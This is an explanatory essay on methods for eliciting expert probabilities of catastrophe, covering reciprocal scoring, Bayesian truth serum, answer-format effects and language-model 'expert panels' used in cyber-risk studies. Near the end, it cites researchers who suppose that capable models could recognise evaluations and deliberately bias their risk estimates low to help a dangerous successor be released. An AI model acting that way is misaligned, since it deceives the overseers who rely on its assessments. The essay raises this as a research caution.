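Suppose an organiser pays each member of Team A $100, minus $10 for every percentage point between her answer and Team B's median. One member thinks the evidence supports 3%. If she expects Team B to study the same evidence carefully, 3% is also her best guess at its median, so she does best by reporting her own estimate. Now suppose a well-known report gives 8%, but she has found an error in it, and correcting the error gives 3%. If she expects Team B to miss the error and answer 8%, she expects to earn $100 by saying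 8% and only $50 by saying 3%. The scheme works when the truth is the easiest answer for people to coordinate on, but a widely known wrong answer can be easier to coordinate on than the truth.

The tournament used a version that avoids this problem. For dates after 2030, participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The reciprocal score measured only those predictions, so a dissenter could state her real view and still score well by predicting that others would disagree. However, the score no longer directly rewards a participant's own forecast. It can only identify people who understand what others think, in the hope that they also judge the risk well.

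In both groups, the people with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Hadshar cites evidence that people with better reciprocal scores tend to be more accurate on short-run questions, and says that if this also held for long-run questions, the lower estimates would deserve more weight.

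However, relying heavily on these results would be a mistake. The top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters predicted the experts' answers no better than the experts did, and scored higher only because they were better at predicting each other's answers. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

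A more basic problem is that people tend to assume others think as they do. In a tournament where most participants gave low estimates, someone who believed 0.4% and assumed everyone else agreed would score well without any insight, while someone who made the same assumption but believed 10% would score badly, even if 10% were right. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk did overestimate other people's long-run forecasts. That could be a sign of poor judgement or just a result of holding a minority view.

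### Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec of MIT published a different scheme in 2004. In his *Bayesian truth serum*, each person answers a question and predicts what share of the panel will give each answer. An answer earns a bonus if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

$$\text{information score}=\ln\frac{\text{actual share who gave this answer}}{\text{predicted share}}$$

(The predicted share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions.) A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

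Suppose a panel answers yes or no to whether the yearly risk of a catastrophic computer worm is above 5%. Everyone predicts that 15% will say yes, but 30% do. Each person who said yes scores ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69, and each person who said no scores ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. Anyone who sincerely holds a view has some evidence, her own opinion, that the view is more common than others suppose, so she should expect her honest answer to earn the higher score. The proof of this assumes a large panel whose members start from the same prior.

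In the best-known application, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices and told some of them that a donation to charity would depend on their truth-serum score. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. This suggests that the incentive made people more candid, which would be useful if, for example, experts at AI companies were playing down a risk in public.

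But a panel can report its beliefs sincerely and still be wrong. Suppose 90% of its members believe a flawed report, and people had predicted that 80% would. Everyone who repeats the report's figure scores ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.12, while the few who spotted the flaw score ln(0.10/0.20) = −0.69.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) used the same two questions to choose an answer instead of to pay people for their answers. Their rule picks the answer that is more popular than the panel predicted, even if most of the panel rejects it.

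Their standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% say yes and expect 80% of people to agree with them. The other 35% know better, but they also know that the mistake is common, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction for "no" is

$$0.65\times 20\%+0.35\times 30\%=23.5\%$$

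The actual share is 35%, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the rule picks it. A majority vote would have been wrong.

The researchers tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall it made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. All of these questions had checkable answers, and at least a few respondents were in a position to know them.

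The rule of choosing the answer that is more common than people expected works when a minority know the truth and also know that others have missed it. A catastrophe panel may not include such people. Hardly anyone in 2022, for example, gave an AI much chance of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. If nobody has the missing knowledge, the rule can pick a shared mistake just because it is slightly more common than people expected.

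The result can also depend on how well one camp predicts the other's answers. Suppose 30% of a panel say that a risk is above 5%, and the other 70% expect only 15% to say so. If the worried members expect 60% to agree with them, the average prediction is 28.5%, and "above 5%" is surprisingly popular. If they expect 70%, the average is 31.5%, and "above 5%" is no longer surprisingly popular, even though nobody has changed their mind about the risk. Since strong believers in AI risk tend to overestimate how worried others are, the rule would probably count against them whether or not they are right about AI.

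### Percentages, odds and comparison events

The remaining check is to ask the panel for the same probability in different forms. Its answers should agree if it is well calibrated, but agreement doesn't prove that it is.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the tournament. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first read ten examples of known probabilities, such as 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president, and then gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". The medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. A commenter on the Institute's announcement pointed out that the change of method had lowered the estimates by nearly six orders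 of magnitude.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked college graduates to name the year in which humanity will die out. Their median was 2500. If the yearly risk were constant, that would imply a chance by 2100 of

$$1-2^{-77/477}\approx 11\%$$

where 477 is the number of years from 2023 to 2500 and 77 the number from 2023 to 2100.

| Question | Median answer | Implied chance of extinction by 2100 |
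|---|---|---|
| Percentage by 2100 | 5% | 5% |
| "1 in X" by 2100, after examples | 1 in 15 million | 0.000007% |
| Year of extinction | 2500 | 11% |

The lowest answer, a 1-in-15-million chance by 2100, would put the median year of extinction about 800 million years away if the rate were constant. It is about 1/650 of the superforecasters' estimate for natural causes alone, the one long-run risk on which they and the experts agreed. So the "1 in X" method didn't reveal a more considered opinion than percentages did. Most people probably have no particular number in mind and take one from whatever the question suggests. A percentage box leads them towards whole numbers, while a list of examples ending in lightning and presidents leads them towards odds of one in millions.

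The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so nobody can tell which did more. One commenter proposed separating the two effects by showing one group the rare examples as percentages and another group common events as "1 in X". The format may matter because, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a risk of "1 in 20" generally looks larger to people than one of 5%. Someone who wants to express "very unlikely" might therefore choose a much bigger X. But that effect is usually modest and can hardly account for a factor of 750,000.

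Risk analysts mainly need to know how much of this applies to specialists. An Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller for the tournament's participants, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but even a much weaker effect would matter. If the experts' answers shifted by a third as many orders of magnitude as the public's, their 3% estimate of the risk of extinction from AI would fall to about 0.03%, less than a tenth of the superforecasters' published estimate.

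Experts' forecasts can still depend on the format of the question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI researchers for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year. The two forms are logically equivalent, but the answers differed on every forecasting question, and the survey team averaged them.

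Asking people to choose from ranges may also affect their estimates, though the available comparison is poor. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard chose from ranges, and the median answer for the probability of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment was 40–60%. AI researchers who typed in their own numbers for a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The ranges may explain little of this gap, because the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced in between.

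People have particular trouble expressing very small probabilities as percentages. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews evidence that people overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid answers close to 0 or 1. Others round small probabilities down to zero. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, between 3% and 6% of the tournament's forecasts on four extinction questions were exactly zero, and superforecasters gave 25 of those 31 zeros. Few of these forecasters can have meant that extinction is impossible, so an analyst who averages log-odds has to guess what probability they had in mind.

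Fine distinctions between small probabilities can be informative, at least on political questions. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasts become less accurate when forecasters have to express them in words or a few broad categories. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman added that precision helped especially with very rare events, such as mass atrocities. Researchers could check those forecasts against outcomes because such events do sometimes happen.

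The Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* includes better ways of eliciting low probabilities in the Institute's research agenda. One inexpensive test would be to randomly assign specialists to answer in percentages or as "1 in X", give both groups the same comparison events, and include some rare events whose frequency the organisers know but the specialists don't. The format that produced more accurate answers on those events would be the better one to use for the catastrophe. A specialist who then said 1 in 1,000 would probably mean it, although she could still be wrong.

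## Panels made of language models

SaferAI's study of complete attacks needed thousands of estimates, far more than its nine human experts could supply. The ransomware model alone had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert per round, each with a range and a written reason. SaferAI had to approach 43 specialists to find those nine. Murray and colleagues therefore had language models stand in for the experts on the other eight kinds of attack.

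Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) thought that people who understand both AI development and a field such as cybersecurity are especially rare. Human panels are also slow. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. (This is Tobias Lorenz, not the Lorenz of the Zurich experiment.) Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's pilot workshop with GPT-5.1 as the experts, which took five minutes and cost $1.69.

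### How a simulated panel works

Scalable Delphi follows RAND's procedure, with a language model in every role:

1. The organiser writes five personas, such as a malware analyst at an antivirus laboratory, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona goes to a separate copy of the same model.
2. Each copy receives the same evidence and gives an estimate with written reasons, without seeing the others' answers.
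3. Another copy acts as mediator. It summarises the spread and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without names and without recommending a figure.
4. Each expert copy receives the summary and revises or confirms its estimate.
5. The final estimate is the mean of the revised ones.

Unlike a person, a language model can answer a question again with no record of its earlier estimate. An organiser can therefore remove one piece of evidence, run the panel again and find out how much the answer depended on it.

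### Tests against known answers

Lorenz and Fritz first tested their panels on numbers they could check. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks with published scores for 10 to 16 AI agents, hid one score at a time, and asked a panel to estimate it from the other scores and descriptions of the agents. One panel used GPT-5.1 and the other Claude Opus 4.1. The correlations between estimates and true scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98 in a later revision).

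A high correlation doesn't show that a panel is accurate, because a panel that was always 20 points too high would still have a perfect correlation. The errors here were small, though, at about 5 percentage points on Cybench. The bigger weakness is that the task was fairly easy. If an older model solves 20% of the challenges and its successor solves 55%, anybody can roughly guess the score of a model released between them. An analyst estimating the chance that a criminal group deploys its malware has no such neighbouring values to work from.

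The second test was whether the panels responded to evidence. On Cybench, the correlation was about zero or negative when the panels saw only anonymous scores, and above 0.85 when they had all the information. The design exaggerates this improvement. Without names, nothing distinguishes the hidden agent from the rest, so a sensible guess is the average of the other scores. The higher the hidden score, the lower that average, so this guess has a correlation of −1 with the truth. On BountyBench, where each agent has three scores, the panels reached about 0.82 without names and more than 0.92 with full information.

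### Agreement with human experts

For the third test, Lorenz and Fritz gave their panels the questions from SaferAI's pilot, in which two groups of human experts had disagreed. Averaged over the five challenges, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates were 5.0 percentage points from those of Group A, one of the human groups, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. The Opus 4.1 panel's estimates were 12.8 points from Group A's and consistently higher.

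The GPT-5.1 result is less impressive than it sounds. The two human groups were 16.6 points apart and the panel was 5.0 points from Group A, so it must have been at least 11.6 points from Group B, and badly wrong if Group B was right. Group A also had only three people with complete answers. Answering 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, adding ten points for each harder challenge, would have been only 3.8 points from its final averages. Such a rule is easy to find with hindsight, but it shows that a close match doesn't require any knowledge of malware.

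Models and people may also agree because the same things mislead them. Like the human experts, the simulated experts started from a 25% baseline and could refer back to their earlier answers. If the order of the questions raised the human estimates, it may have raised the models' estimates too.

The model panels and human groups disagreed most on the two-hour challenge. The model panels estimated a 51% to 61% chance of success, and the human groups estimated 30% to 39%. The human experts had noticed that this challenge was technically easier than its solving time suggested, and the models' estimates may not have accounted for this.

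### Simulated experts in SaferAI's risk models

SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas. It prompted the model to break each benchmark task into steps, assess their difficulty, make a first estimate, consider the range and then give a final answer. Murray and colleagues used a single round because a second had made little difference in early trials.

Only one risk model had estimates from both simulated and human experts. For probabilities, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower. The human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large.

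The simulated experts also varied less than the human ones and sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI model. That is inconsistent, because the prompt specified that the more capable model could do everything the weaker one could.

In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the modelled risk fell when attackers gained access to the best AI of the time. The simulated experts' stated reason was that unreliable tools could hinder a skilled attacker. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the average by itself. Suppose an attack costs $1 million nineteen times out of twenty and $41 million once, for an average of $3 million. A simulated expert who raises the usual cost to $1.2 million but leaves out the rare case cuts the average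 by more than half.

One human cybersecurity expert checked all the simulated uplift values for implausible ones. Such a review can catch an absurd number, but it is unlikely to reveal that a whole set of estimates is too low by a factor of two, since each one may look reasonable. The reviewer also had no real outcomes to compare the estimates with.

Another model might have given very different results. Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's human study with their two panels. The table gives the median final answers for an AI model that can solve the hardest benchmark tasks, and the last row gives their product.

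| Quantity | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

The Opus 4.1 panel's answers imply about 19 times as many attacks as the GPT-5.1 panel's, though this figure comes from multiplying medians and is only a rough guide. Both panels listed the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so their written reasons don't explain the gap. SaferAI's simulated experts gave lower figures than people did, but this table shows that language models don't always err on the low side.

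### Whether personas add diversity

Giving one model several personas adds little diversity. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security specialists with five identical superforecasters, the panels' estimates on the pilot questions changed by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1.

Base models differ more than personas on the same model do. In the revised paper, personas differed by 2.4 percentage points and base models by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, personas differed by only 0.5 points, while base models still differed by 4.4. An analyst who used the spread among personas to measure uncertainty would think the estimate had become almost five times as precise, although the panel had received no new evidence.

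A question about ransom payments shows how personas can share an error. SaferAI wrote in its worksheet that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. It wanted an estimate of the average among victims who pay, and the human experts gave one. But the wording could also mean the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing, which is $165,000. In each model panel, four of the five personas started from that lower figure.

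The remaining Opus 4.1 persona answered $575,000, in line with the intended meaning. The mediator then reported that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, and this persona lowered its answer to $275,000. The equivalent GPT-5.1 persona kept its high answer and explained that the others had probably interpreted the question differently.

After the researchers clarified the wording, all ten personas started within 6% of $550,000. For the most capable AI, the five GPT-5.1 personas then answered between $650,000 and $750,000, and the five Opus 4.1 personas between $900,000 and $1.4 million. The choice of base model therefore mattered more than the choice of persona. Repeating the whole study with GPT-5.1 cost about $11, so an organiser could use a simulated panel to find ambiguous questions before paying human experts.

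Simulated experts also refer to the group's opinion far more often than human experts do. About 46% of the GPT-5.1 panel's written reasons and 50% of the Opus 4.1 panel's cited the panel's average or feedback, compared with 0.6% of the human experts' reasons. Only second-round answers could cite feedback, so nearly all of the models' second-round answers must have. This makes a second round riskier for a simulated panel than for a human one.

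### How often different models make the same mistake

Using several base models helps only if their errors differ. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests were systematically correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined hundreds of models and found substantial agreement between pairs of models even when both were wrong. In one extreme case, models from Google and the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

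More accurate models had more correlated errors. Replacing a weak model with a strong one may therefore improve the individual answers but leave the panel with fewer effectively independent judgements.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

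At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But nobody can know in advance which estimate of a catastrophe's probability is right, so the majority vote is a closer comparison for a panel estimating risk. Legal questions with fixed options are still very different from risk estimates, and models' errors could be more or less correlated on risk questions.

### Model crowds and human crowds

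Forecasting tournaments provide a more direct comparison because researchers eventually learn the answers. Lorenz and Fritz cite two early studies from 2024. In one, a system that looked up information approached the accuracy of a human crowd. In the other, the pooled forecasts of several models were statistically indistinguishable from a human crowd's. The second result can mean that the models and the crowd were equally accurate, or just that the study had too few questions to detect a difference.

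The models in those studies are now obsolete. Critics dispute the more recent claim that AI has matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Jackson and colleagues point out that ForecastBench has not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. Even if the claim is right, good forecasts of elections or prices would be only indirect evidence that a model can estimate how many criminals will use AI.

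### Published answers in the training data

A simulated panel may look accurate because the answers were in its model's training data. Cybench appeared in August 2024, before the training data of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 ended, but memory explains little of the panels' success on it. When Lorenz and Fritz asked both models for the agents' Cybench scores without any other information, the models missed by 18.9 and 13.4 points, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 points in the main test. For agents whose results appeared after the training data ended, the errors were only slightly larger than in the main test, at 5.3 and 6.7 points.

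The models couldn't have memorised SaferAI's pilot either, because it came out in March 2025, after their training data ended. But estimates of catastrophic AI risk have been online for years, including those from the 2022 tournament. If a simulated panel today puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, it may be repeating the tournament experts' published median. Ten models could agree on 3% because of that one source. Later models may then learn from reports of this agreement and repeat the figure, which would make it look even better supported.

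### Models that judge the risk from models

A language model that estimates the danger from AI is assessing systems much like itself, a problem Jackson and colleagues call "epistemic circularity". In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stood in for the experts, and its Cybench score helped set the level of ability treated as the best available. If the training data contain little about how criminal groups recruit and organise, every model trained on similar data may misjudge how quickly such groups would adopt AI.

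They also warn that more capable models may become better at recognising an evaluation and could then strategically bias their estimates. A model that gave falsely low estimates could help a dangerous successor get released. Using models from several companies would offer some protection, but less if the models' errors are correlated.

Jackson and colleagues don't think this rules out simulated experts, because human experts are so scarce. They recommend more validation and procedures that combine models with human oversight. They also suggest comparing parts of a risk model with the results of controlled trials. An organiser could test a simulated panel this way by asking models to forecast a trial whose results came out after their training data ended. Human forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with AI models would succeed in the laboratory trial, so coming closer to the actual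 result would be better evidence of a simulated panel's accuracy than matching the human forecast.
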